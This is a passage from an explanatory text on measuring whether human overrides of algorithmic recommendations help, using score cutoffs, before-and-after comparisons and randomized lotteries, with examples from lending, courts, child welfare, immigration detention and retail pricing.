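One year's log cannot justify dismissing someone. In the invented court, the lowest-ranked reviewer would typically appear about 13 points worse than the algorithm, yet would still have about a one in eight chance of being better than the average colleague, even if everyone's cases were comparable. Shrinkage is justified by good decisions on average across many people, but an individual can still lose their job by mistake. A manager considering dismissal needs several years of that person's outcomes and someone to read the files.

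## Comparing cases just above and just below a score cutoff

Organisations often treat cases differently once a risk score passes a fixed number. Suppose the lender now approves applicants automatically if their predicted default risk is below 10% and sends the rest to an officer. An applicant at 9.9% is almost identical to one at 10.1%, but only the second gets a review. If results change sharply at 10%, the review is probably the cause.

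Regression discontinuity is a method for estimating such jumps. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960 to study how public recognition affected students' chances of getting a scholarship. Unlike comparisons based on a rota, the method would work with a single officer, but it covers only cases near the cutoff.

### Estimating the jump

Let S be the score and c the cutoff. The analyst estimates

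jump = average Y as S approaches c from above − average Y as S approaches c from below

This equals the effect of review at the cutoff under a continuity assumption: the average results that applications would have with a review and without one must both change smoothly as the score passes c. Applicants at 10.1% can be slightly riskier than those at 9.9%, as long as nothing except the review changes suddenly there. The officers can have any amount of private information, because the analyst compares all applications on each side, including those the officers refused.

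Few applications fall exactly at the cutoff, so the analyst has to use a wider band, where risk differs between the two sides. Suppose that at 10% risk the lender earns 0.40 units per application without review and 0.56 with it, a gain of 0.16. Suppose also that each additional percentage point of risk lowers earnings by 0.06 units without review and by 0.04 with it. Average earnings would be 0.46 for applicants between 8% and 10% and 0.52 for those between 10% and 12%, so an analyst who compared these averages would estimate a gain of only 0.06.

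Local linear estimation corrects for these slopes. On each side of the cutoff, the analyst chooses a and b to minimize

Σ K(S − c) × (Y − a − b(S − c))²

where the weight K is largest for cases near the cutoff and falls to zero at the edge of the band. The fitted a is the estimated average at the cutoff, and the jump is the difference between the two values of a. A narrow band makes a straight line more realistic but leaves fewer cases. Standard software chooses the width and adjusts the confidence interval for curvature that the lines miss.

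The correction makes the estimate less precise, because each line is used to estimate the outcome at the cutoff, which is at the edge of its data. With evenly spread scores and equal weights, the standard error is twice that of a simple comparison of averages. With 1,000 applications on each side, the lender's estimate of 0.16 would have a standard error of about 0.15.

### Checking the cutoff

Continuity fails if people can choose which side of the cutoff a case falls on. A branch employee who wants to spare a good customer the wait for a review might round up the customer's income to bring the predicted risk below 10%. The applicants just below the cutoff would then be unusually safe, and review would look worse than it is. Such manipulation usually leaves a bulge in the distribution of scores. If the lender had 400 applicants between 9% and 10% but only 250 between 10% and 11%, while other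 neighbouring bands differed by about 20, the gap would suggest manipulation, and the lender should find out who enters the data.

The analyst can also check for jumps where none should appear. Age and past arrears are determined before the review, so they should not jump at 10%. Earnings should not jump at invented cutoffs such as 8% or 13%. Passing these tests does not prove continuity, because the analyst still cannot see how reviewed applications would have turned out without review.

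The tests can also miss another rule that starts at the same score. If the lender also charges a higher interest rate at scores of 10% and above, the jump combines the effects of the rate and the review, even though the applicants are comparable. The analyst has to read the lending rules to find this out. An older log sometimes helps separate the effects. In Kentucky, for example, risk categories existed before the state attached a lenient recommendation to some of them, so an analyst can subtract the earlier jump from the later one.

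If the log lacks past scores, obtaining them can require collecting more data, as Liu and colleagues note. A score with only a few possible values weakens the method, because the cases nearest the cutoff may then differ considerably in risk.

### Three kinds of cutoff

A review cutoff determines whether a person looks at the case. A recommendation cutoff changes the advice a reviewer sees, but a reviewer decides the cases on both sides of it. An automatic cutoff changes the decision itself, with no reviewer on either side.

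Suppose the lender has all three. Officers review applications at 10% or above, and the recommendation they see changes from approve to refuse at 17%. For small online loans, which officers never handle, the computer approves applicants below 12% and refuses the rest. The table gives the estimated results per 100 applications at each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Review (10%) | Computer approves 100, 10 default, earns 40 units | Officers approve 92, 6 default, earn 56 units |
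| Recommendation (17%) | Officers approve 80, 10 default, earn 20 units | Officers approve 50, 4 default, earn 26 units |
| Automatic (12%, online loans) | Computer approves 100, 12 default, earns 28 units | Computer refuses 100, earns 0 units |

At the review cutoff, officers add 16 units per 100 applications, before subtracting the cost of their time. The computer approves everyone just below 10%, and their outcomes show that about 10 in 100 borderline applicants would default if all were approved. Just above the cutoff, officers approved 92 of every 100 applicants and 6 of those defaulted, so about 4 of the 8 they refused would have defaulted. Because the computer carries out the recommendation to approve, the 16 units are also the override value for borderline cases, measured against the recommendation as issued. A review cutoff can therefore make it possible to estimate the value of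 harsh overrides despite selective labels.

At the recommendation cutoff, the approval rate falls from 80% to 50%, so the recommendation changes the decision for 30 applicants in 100. These yielding decisions account for 6 additional defaults, a default rate of 20%, so each of these loans loses 0.2 units on average. This calculation divides the jump in results by the jump in decisions, using the recommendation as an instrument, like the rota. Economists call the design a fuzzy regression discontinuity because the cutoff changes only some decisions. The estimate requires that the recommendation affects the result only through the decision, and that no officer responds to it by doing the opposite.

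Overrides contribute nothing to this estimate because officers would decide those cases the same way on either side of the cutoff. They approve 50 applicants just above 17% and refuse 20 just below it, both against the recommendation. If d of those 20 would have defaulted, the harsh overrides are worth 6d − 20 units, which could be anywhere from −20 to +100, and both jumps are the same for every d. The 50 lenient overrides are worth 26 units, but the lender learns that from repayment records, not from the discontinuity.

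Borderline online loans at the automatic cutoff earn 0.28 units each, so the lender should approve some applicants above 12%. No officer handles these applications, so this result doesn't measure the value of overrides.

### Deferral to human experts

A deferring system is a model that decides some cases and passes the others to a person, usually when a score suggests the person is more likely to be right. The threshold on that score is a review cutoff. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) evaluates seven such systems on five datasets. One dataset is simulated, and the others contain photographs of everyday objects, images of galaxies, offensive online posts and chest X-rays. The researchers set each system's cutoff so the model would keep between 10% and 90% of cases.

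In the first scenario, the evaluator can also run the model on deferred cases. The effect of deferring is then the human accuracy on those cases minus the model's. For the most accurate system on the hate speech data, deferring a tenth of the posts raised accuracy on those posts by 29.5 percentage points. Accuracy over all posts rose by a tenth as much, from 87.8% to 90.8%. The largest gain for the most accurate system on the X-rays was 20.9 points. On the galaxy images, deferring most cases reduced accuracy, and the gains from deferring a few were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

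The largest gain in the study, 89 points on deferred X-rays, came from a system with a poor model, which was right only 51% of the time when it classified every image itself.

The researchers also conclude that deferring X-rays benefits male patients but not female ones, because only the gains for men were statistically significant. When the model kept 80% of cases, the gains were 26 points for men and 15 for women. The reported p-values imply that this 11-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the data do not clearly show that women benefit less.

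In the second scenario, the evaluator has no model predictions for deferred cases and must use regression discontinuity. This worked well on the simulated data, where the test set had about 10,000 cases. For the most accurate system, the estimated effect of human review at the threshold was −36 points when the model kept 20% of cases and +49 points when it kept 60%. That system's overall accuracy was highest when the model kept between 40% and 50% of cases, where the effect should be near zero. The system should defer more cases if people do better than the model at the threshold and fewer if they do worse.

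The real datasets were much less informative. Only 13 of 243 discontinuity estimates were significant, and ten of those were negative estimates for galaxy images. The checks failed for these images because estimates at false cutoffs were also significant and the distribution of scores jumped at most thresholds, although nobody had manipulated the scores. The scores were bunched around one value, so tiny differences in score went with large differences in accuracy.

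Small test sets are one reason for the other weak results. The X-ray test set had roughly 900 images. When the best system's model decided 80% of them and deferred the rest, the direct comparison gave a gain of 21 points across all deferred cases. The discontinuity estimate for cases at the threshold was 8 points, with a standard error of about 8. The two estimates can differ because they describe different cases, but the second is too imprecise to guide a decision.

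The experiments were also easier than most override studies because they had no selective labels. The true label was known for every image and post, whoever classified it.

The human answers came from existing annotations, so the annotators did not know that a model had deferred the case to them. In a working system, reviewers might try harder on deferred cases. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people about the deferral improved their accuracy on cases where the model was right. A discontinuity estimate from a deployed system would include the effect of any extra effort, which might disappear if the organisation sent every case to review.

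### Recommendations and flags

Virginia courts use a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, and defendants who score below the cutoff are recommended for diversion from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, find that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it and received sentences about 23% shorter. In an earlier version of their bail court study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) examine the cutoff where the recommendation changes to detention. Release rates fell by 14 percentage points there.

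Virginia judges rejected the tool's recommendation much more often than it changed their decisions. They diverted fewer than half of the defendants whom the tool recommended for diversion. The decisions to send the others to jail or prison were harsh overrides, and the 6-point jump does not show whether those decisions were worthwhile.

Stevenson and Doleac also use the cutoffs as an instrument for incarceration, and find that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This estimate applies to defendants whose incarceration depended on the recommendation. It may overstate the effect of incarceration, because the recommendation could also have affected reoffending through sentence length, if judges gave shorter sentences to some people they would have imprisoned anyway.

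Cowgill's working paper *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018) applies the method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that sorts defendants into classes. Defendants just above and just below a class boundary get different labels, although their measured risk is nearly the same. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that Cowgill, using data published by the news organisation ProPublica, found a "non-trivial effect" at these boundaries. It leaves open whether Cowgill corrected an error in how ProPublica processed the data. Either way, an effect on judges' decisions would show that the labels matter, but not whether the judges' departures from them were good or bad.

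TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, study a Wikipedia tool that flags edits when a model's estimated probability of damage passes an arbitrary threshold. A flag can affect both whether moderators look at an edit and how they judge it. In data from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020, moderators reverted flagged edits more often than similar unflagged ones. The effect was larger for established editors, whose edits moderators might otherwise have trusted, than for newcomers, whom moderators already watched closely.

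This study has a rough measure of whether the decisions were good, because other Wikipedia users can undo a revert they disagree with. Users were less likely to undo reverts of flagged edits. The flags may have helped moderators choose better edits to revert, but users who saw a flag may have been more reluctant to undo the revert. The measure also covers only reverts, so it does not show whether moderators were right to leave other flagged edits alone.

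### Rules with many inputs

An algorithm may apply several conditions at once. The lender's algorithm might recommend refusal if predicted risk exceeds 17%, or if debt payments exceed 40% of income and the applicant has been employed for less than a year. Applicants then can't all be placed on a single score. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) recovers the comparison by running the algorithm on slightly altered versions of each case.

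1. Put the numerical features on a common scale and draw many random points within a small distance δ of the applicant.
2. Run the algorithm on each point and average the results. If it recommends approval at 30 of 100 points, the applicant's approximate propensity score is 0.3.
3. Drop applicants with a score of 0 or 1, who are not near any boundary.
4. Use the recommendation as an instrument for the decision among the others, controlling for the score.

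An applicant on a straight part of the boundary has a score of about 0.5, and the score moves towards 0 or 1 farther from the boundary. Comparing approvals and refusals among applicants with similar scores avoids comparing people deep inside one region with people at the edge of another. The method also works for algorithms that make some recommendations at random. The analyst needs the exact version of the algorithm that was in use and should try several values of δ.

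Narita and Yata applied the method to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which depended on a formula that used several hospital characteristics. Eligibility increased a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. An ordinary regression suggested that each additional $1 million let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Using eligibility as an instrument without the propensity score reduced the estimate to 3.25. When they included the score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients. They interpret this as little or no benefit from the funding.

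For an algorithm that issues recommendations, the method still measures the effect of handing over decisions, not the effect of overrides. An organisation whose routing rule has many inputs could instead use whether a case was sent to review as the instrument. This would estimate the average value of review along the rule's whole boundary.

### From borderline to confident cases

The lender might want to know whether officers should also review applicants with a predicted risk of 2%, whom it now approves automatically. At the 10% cutoff, review gains 0.16 units per application. The slopes of the two fitted lines differ by 0.02 units per percentage point, so the gain should be about 0.14 at 9%. If the lines stayed straight, the gain would reach zero at about 2%.

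The same decline would occur if officers were equally perceptive at every level of risk. At the cutoff, they refuse 4 of the 10 applicants who would default and 4 of the 90 who would repay. If they refused the same share of each group at 2% risk, then per 100 applicants they would turn away 0.8 who would default, saving 4 units, and about 4.4 who would repay, losing 4.4 units. Officers who add a lot of value in borderline cases can therefore add none where the algorithm is confident and right.

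The hate speech data of Palomba and colleagues show a similar decline, since both human and model accuracy are available for the whole test set. For the most accurate system, people were about 30 points more accurate than the model on the 10% of posts ranked highest for deferral. By subtraction, they were about 11 points more accurate on the next 20% and about 3 points less accurate on the remaining 70%. An analyst who applied the gain in the first group to all posts would have overestimated the benefit of full human review tenfold.

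But review could also be worth more in confident cases than a line predicts. If a clerk types an income of 30,000 as 300,000, the algorithm may assign a very low risk, and an officer who saw the payslip would notice the mistake. Such errors may be more common among applicants with very low scores than among those near 10%, and comparing cases at the cutoff doesn't measure how often they occur at those low scores.

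Comparing branches with different cutoffs can provide evidence across a wider range of scores. If one branch starts review at 6% and another at 10%, only the first reviews applications between 6% and 10%. Neither reviews applications below 6%, so the analyst can see there how the branches' results differ without review. By assuming that this difference would have stayed the same up to 10%, the analyst can estimate the gain from review between 6% and 10%. This assumption is more credible if the branches serve similar customers and their officers work in similar ways. For applicants at 2%, whom neither branch reviews, the lender would still be relying on the shape of the lines.

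## Studies of introducing or changing an algorithm

When an organisation introduces or changes an algorithm, an analyst can compare its log from before and after the change. If the algorithm is new, this compares people deciding without it to people deciding with it, which measures the effect of the recommendations on decisions and results, not the value of the overrides. An analyst can estimate that value from a policy change only if the change affects people's right to override or what happens to a case after an override.

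### Before-and-after comparison and difference-in-differences

Suppose the lender's northern branches start showing officers the algorithm's recommendations in January, while the southern branches continue without them. The table gives earnings per 100 applications.

| Branches | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Southern | 42 | 49 | +7 |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the northern row and credits the recommendations with 12 units. This is right only if northern earnings would otherwise have stayed at 40. But the southern branches earned 7 units more without any recommendations, perhaps because the economy improved. Difference-in-differences subtracts that change:

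effect = (52 − 40) − (49 − 42) = 5 units per 100 applications

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the recommendations, northern earnings would have risen by the same 7 units as southern earnings. The two regions don't have to earn the same amount, and officers can have any amount of private information. The lender can check whether earnings moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have done so in the year after the change, because nobody sees what the northern branches would have earned without recommendations. If a large employer in the south closed that year, the algorithm would look better than it was, however many applications the log contained.

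The assumption also depends on whether changes in earnings are measured in units or percentages. Suppose southern earnings had risen from 20 to 27. If northern earnings would also have risen by 7 units without the recommendations, the recommendations raised them by 5 units. If northern earnings would instead have risen by the same 35%, the recommendations lowered them by 2 units.

Selective labels do not affect this calculation, because average earnings include every application, with refusals at 0.

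To value overrides instead, the lender would need to make a different change. Suppose northern officers already saw recommendations, and in January the lender made them binding there. If northern earnings fell from 55 to 53 while southern earnings rose from 50 to 52, removing overrides cost 4 units per 100 applications, so the overrides were worth +4 measured against the recommendation as issued. The northern branches would also make the loans that officers used to refuse, so the lender would begin to collect the missing repayment records. It would have to keep recording what the officers would have decided to know which loans these were.

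Studying the effect of a rule that supervisors must approve every override would give a narrower estimate. It would cover only the value of the overrides that supervisors block or that officers stop attempting.

### Courts that adopted risk scores

Travis County, Texas, introduced a pretrial risk score on January 14, 2013. Staff calculated it from six facts about the defendant, such as employment and past failures to appear in court, and often added a recommendation. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares defendants booked just before and just after that date. Release on a non-financial bond rose by 6.5%, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there was some suggestive evidence that nonviolent crime did.

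An earlier version by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) reports that the county had not publicised the exact start date, and that neither the number of people booked nor their recorded characteristics changed much around it. As a further check, the researchers repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had happened. About 98% of these gave a smaller increase in non-financial bonds than the real date did.

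Neither effect lasted more than two months. Judges and staff had received training around the start date, and the researchers suggest that judges may have paid less attention to the scores once they were no longer new. This would not be visible in the log, because about three quarters of defendants booked after the change had a score. An analyst using only the first few weeks of data would expect a lasting reduction in detention, and one comparing 2012 with 2014 might conclude that the score had never had any effect.

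In Virginia, courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s for some felony defendants but not others. Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences to compare eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Among people convicted of nonviolent offences, those with low scores received shorter sentences and those with high scores received longer ones, but average incarceration rates and sentence lengths did not change. If the scores had helped judges identify risk, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

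Judges' treatment of young defendants is part of the explanation. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young people tend to get high scores, but courts have long considered youth a reason for leniency. The researchers estimate that adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the relative increase was 15 points.

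An analyst who counts only reoffending would score many of these lenient overrides as mistakes, although they may reflect a different aim rather than a poor forecast. The simulation estimates sentences but not the crimes that longer sentences would have prevented, so it does not give the value of the overrides. Reoffending was also hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' predictions explained less than 3% of its variation.

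*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a study by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues in the UCLA Law Review, examines sentencing in Broward County, Florida, before and after its courts adopted COMPAS. The researchers used more than ten thousand court records to build a causal graph, a diagram of how recorded factors influence one another and the decision. After the change, people with low scores were much less likely to be sent to jail or prison than similar people had been before it, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because their scores differed.

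This study also compares judges who had a score with judges who did not. The causal graph can adjust for recorded changes in who came to court. But all the records come from one county, so if local sentencing customs changed in the same years, the estimate would include the effect of that change. Bahl and colleagues describe their results as potential associations.

### Adding recommendations to an existing score in Kentucky

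In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) compares results before and after each of several changes to pretrial risk assessment in Kentucky. According to Sloan and colleagues' summary, risk assessment changed how judges set bail, and both missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. They also report some evidence that the effects faded.

One of the changes was a law that took effect on June 8, 2011. It required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which had been optional, and recommended lenient bail for most defendants. It also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of these provisions, but Albright isolates the effect of the lenient-bail recommendation.

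Pretrial officers scored each case from 0 to 24 and told the judge by phone only the risk level: low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The state calculated the scores the same way from March 2011 to June 2013. From June 2011, it recommended lenient bail (no requirement to post money) for low and moderate scores and made no recommendation for high ones. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

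The sample has about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The difference-in-differences estimate, with high-risk cases as the comparison group, is an increase of 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Leniency in high-risk cases hardly changed, so the estimate is about the same whether trends are assumed to be parallel in percentage points or in percentages. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the law, but that check covers less than three months.

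The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, looks at the cutoff between scores of 13 and 14. After June 2011, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 points higher just below the cutoff than just above it. The recommendation accounts for only part of this jump. The risk label also changes from moderate to high at the cutoff, and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rises from about 40% to about 60%. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label and F the effect of the difference in convictions. Then

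jump after the law = R + L + F

jump before the law = L + F

Subtracting the second from the first leaves R, provided L and F were the same in both periods. The earlier jump was 6.5 points, so R is 6.2 points.

This subtraction needs a correction because some judges may not have heard the risk level while it was optional. If judges heard it in a share ω of the earlier cases, the earlier jump was only ωL + F, and the subtraction gives R + (1 − ω)L. Albright estimates ω from the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

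| Cutoff | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13/14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5/6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The second row suggests that ω is about 0.8 (7.9/9.9). If neither a high-risk label nor a felony record makes judges more lenient, L is between 0 and about 8.1 points (6.5/0.8). R is therefore between 4.6 points (6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1) and 6.2 points. Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, and dividing R by that rate gives Albright's increase of 30–40%. This range does not account for sampling error, which is considerable for the short period before the law.

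Albright also looks at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge would learn nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame when they follow a recommendation and the defendant then misses court or is rearrested.

As in Virginia, judges overrode the recommendation much more often than it changed their decisions. Just below the cutoff, after the law, they overrode it in about 71 of every 100 cases, and it changed their decision in about 5 or 6. Albright's estimate covers only the decisions that the recommendation changed, so it does not measure the value of the harsh overrides.

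The change in arrests could have distorted the results by changing which defendants appeared in the log. If police stop arresting people for minor offences, the remaining defendants face more serious charges on average, and judges may appear stricter even if they would treat each defendant as before. Albright therefore excluded the offences affected by this part of the law.

A lender can have the same problem. Suppose it earns 0.6 units per application from salaried applicants and 0.1 from self-employed ones, who make up half of the total. If brokers learn that the new algorithm is strict with self-employed people and send many of them elsewhere, the self-employed share might fall to a fifth. Earnings would then rise from 35 to 50 units per 100 applications without any improvement in decisions. Weighting the later applications to match the earlier mix would correct for this, but only for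 characteristics recorded in the log.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Faults in a tool can also be natural experiments, because they change what reviewers see without changing the case. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study such a fault at the Allegheny County hotline. In August 2016, the county began showing staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It labelled the riskiest calls as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, so some of the displayed scores were wrong.

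The researchers recalculated the scores. Staff had investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label, but 57% of the labelled calls that should not have had one. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale.

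Staff could have produced this pattern without noticing any fault. They still had the details of the call and the county's records, including correct values for the faulty inputs, and they had learned the job before the score existed. If they relied mainly on those sources, they would depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones. The study therefore shows that people can compensate for bad inputs when they have the correct information elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognise a bad prediction made from correct inputs.

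Two of the findings are hard to reconcile. Staff investigated calls that should have been labelled mandatory about equally often whatever score they saw, which suggests the displayed score did not affect their decisions on these calls. Yet they investigated 58% of such calls before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

The recalculated scores may partly explain this, because they sometimes used information that had changed since the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If investigations led to these changes, investigated families will look riskier in retrospect, and staff will seem to have recognised a risk that nobody had yet recorded. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these updates to have affected the scores less than the database fault did.

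Mistakes in calculating Maryland's sentencing guidelines created a similar experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that earlier research there found judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The hotline staff, by contrast, corrected low scores more readily than high ones. How well people catch errors may therefore depend on which kind worries them more.

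The only outcome in the hotline data is whether the county provided services after an investigation. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county provided services to more than half of those whose score had been too low and to 15% of the others. This supports the decisions to investigate, although providing services is itself another worker's decision.

No such outcome exists for calls that staff closed. Staff overrode 43 of every 100 wrongly applied mandatory labels. To value those overrides, an analyst would need to know what happened to the children afterwards and what an investigation would have changed. Even a correct score is only a prediction, so agreement with it cannot establish the value of an override.

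### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a tool that assessed whether people it had arrested might flee or endanger the public. On June 5, 2017, the agency removed the option to recommend release, so the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. The agency also reduced referrals by two thirds, and the tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and after that date and finds that the share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%.

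Before the change, officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, but Hausman reports that they overrode recommendations to release well over half the time. After the change, the tool recommended detention for many more people, yet officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often. When officers did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

The officers may have noticed that the advice had become less informative and followed it anyway, because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes an official statement that the agency removed the release recommendation to align its processes with an executive order. An officer who took the new recommendations as instructions would follow them even without believing that they were accurate.

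Officers' behaviour may also have influenced the tool. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) examines records from the New York area. For people who posed a low risk to public safety, the override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, before ICE changed the tool. The rate fell quickly once the tool stopped recommending release. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it and adjusted it to reduce disagreement.

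Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that officers overrode nearly 22% of the risk assessment tool's decisions in its first year, and that changes to the tool in 2014 reduced the rate to 7.6%. An override rate can therefore fall because an agency has changed its tool to agree with its staff.

The population in the log also changed. In February 2017, officers received new instructions to treat all immigration violations alike. Low-risk people then rose from about 15% to more than 30% of those ICE detained without bond in the New York area. More arrests of low-risk people would tend to raise the release rate, while officers' growing preference for detention would lower it, so a comparison of 2016 with 2018 would mix both trends with the effect of the tool. Hausman's comparison largely avoids this problem because the new instructions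 were in force both before and after June 5. Hausman acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing the release recommendation from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores.

With later court records, an analyst could compare missed hearings per person arrested before and after June 5. This would help estimate the value of the additional detentions that the change caused, but not of the earlier overrides. An officer who made a harsh override before the change, detaining someone the tool recommended releasing, might have detained a similar person afterwards on the tool's advice. Both people were detained, so comparing the two periods cannot show whether either would have appeared in court if released.

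## Randomizing a small share of cases

To find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, a lender can lend to some of them. If it chooses them by lottery, they differ from the other refused applicants only by chance, whatever the officers knew about them.

In the original log, the officers made 400 harsh overrides, and the override value was 6d − 160 units, where d is the number of those 400 applicants who would have defaulted. Suppose the lender picks 40 of the 400 at random and approves them anyway, and 6 default. At that 15% default rate, the estimate of d is 60 and the estimated override value is +200 units.

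The default rate has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85/40), or about 5.6 percentage points. Each point corresponds to 4 defaults among the 400, worth 24 units, so the 95% interval for the override value is about −66 to +466. With 160 randomized cases and the same default rate, the interval would shrink to about +67 to +333, and the lender could be fairly confident that the overrides made money. (The normal approximation is rough with only 6 defaults. An exact binomial interval for the smaller sample runs from about −23 to +556.)

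The lender learns less from the lottery about the harsh overrides alone. If d is 60, they lost 40 units and the lenient overrides gained 240. The lender would need about 1,800 randomized cases to distinguish a default rate of 15% from the break-even rate of one in six, and the officers refused only 400 people.

The experiment costs little here because the 40 loans earned 34 − 30 = 4 units overall. If 12 of the borrowers had defaulted instead of 6, the lender would have lost 32 units.

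Officers should record their decisions before the draw and not know which refusals the lender will reverse. An officer who knows that a lottery may reverse a refusal might take less care over it. Borrowers approved through the draw should also get the same terms and service as other borrowers, because the calculation assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision.

### What each lottery identifies

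The lender could use chance at four different points.

| What the lottery decides | What it identifies | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the officer sees the recommendation | The effect of showing it (human-with-algorithm minus human-alone) | Override value against the recommendation as issued |
| Which officer gets the case | Differences between officers' results | Outcomes for applicants whom every officer refuses |
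| Where a cutoff lies within a narrow band | The effect of crossing the cutoff for cases in the band | Effects outside the band |
| Whether a proposed override takes effect | Override value against the recommendation as issued | What officers would decide without recommendations |

The first option suits courts and public agencies, because a person still makes every decision. The second stops managers from passing difficult applications to a favourite officer, which the rota allows. *Discretion in the Loop* recommends this option for college advising, where randomly assigning advisers to students could help separate the effect of advisers' discretion from that of the tool.

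Lenders have already randomized decisions within a band of credit scores. In *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, Karlan and Zinman used credit scoring to assign small loans at random among 1,601 applicants in the Philippines. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, these applicants had scores in the middle of the range, and the lottery accepted 1,272 and rejected 329. The researchers were studying how credit affects borrowers, but the same design also produces repayment records for people whom a stricter cutoff would exclude. It covers the whole band, whereas a regression discontinuity covers only cases close to the cutoff.

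As with fixed cutoffs, the result depends on whether the cutoff controls the review, the recommendation or the decision itself.

A later human decision can also weaken the lottery. Innovations for Poverty Action also describes a plan for the Development Bank of the Philippines in which software randomly approves applicants just below the usual minimum score, and a credit committee then reviews the approved loans. If the committee rejects some, the analyst should still compare everyone the lottery approved with everyone it refused. Leaving out the applicants the committee rejected would bring the committee's private information back into the estimate.

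### Blocking overrides at two retailers

The lender needs the fourth lottery only for harsh overrides, because the log already contains the outcomes of lenient ones. A shop sees sales only at the price it charged, so whether an override raises or lowers the price, the log doesn't show what would have sold at the algorithm's price.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets most prices there, and category managers can replace them with a discount that applies in every country. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the half of managers' proposed discounts that ranked lowest by forecast profit margin, and the researchers blocked a random share of these without the managers' knowledge. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue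 by 60% and increased profit by 237%.

The second experiment covered the whole assortment in eight countries for 13 days. Among products with a proposed override, blocking the override reduced revenue by 38% but had no statistically significant effect on profit. Blocking the proposals that the forecast ranked in the upper half did reduce profit. A company that had run only the first experiment might have abolished all overrides, including the profitable ones.

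Customers who find one pair of boots expensive may buy another, so blocking one override can change sales of other products. The researchers therefore randomized by cluster of similar products. Two weeks may be too short to measure the full value of a discount, because managers sometimes cut prices to clear stock that would otherwise be unsold months later.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a similar split at a car parts retailer. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle. At both companies, the evidence favours restricting overrides by type of case over allowing or forbidding all of them.

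### Recording the probabilities

A lottery can give different cases different chances, but the log must record the chance each case had. Suppose the lender approves 20 of the 100 refused applicants in the low-risk band and 20 of the 300 in the middle band. Of those approved, 1 defaults in the low-risk band and 4 default in the middle band.

Each low-risk loan represents 5 refused applicants and each middle-band loan represents 15. Weighting the one low-risk default and the four middle-band defaults accordingly gives a d of 1 × 5 + 4 × 15 = 65 and an override value of +230. An analyst who ignored the risk bands would use the raw default rate of 12.5% (5 of 40 loans) and get a d of 50 and an override value of +140. Huelden and colleagues also weighted their data, because the chance of blocking varied between groups of products.

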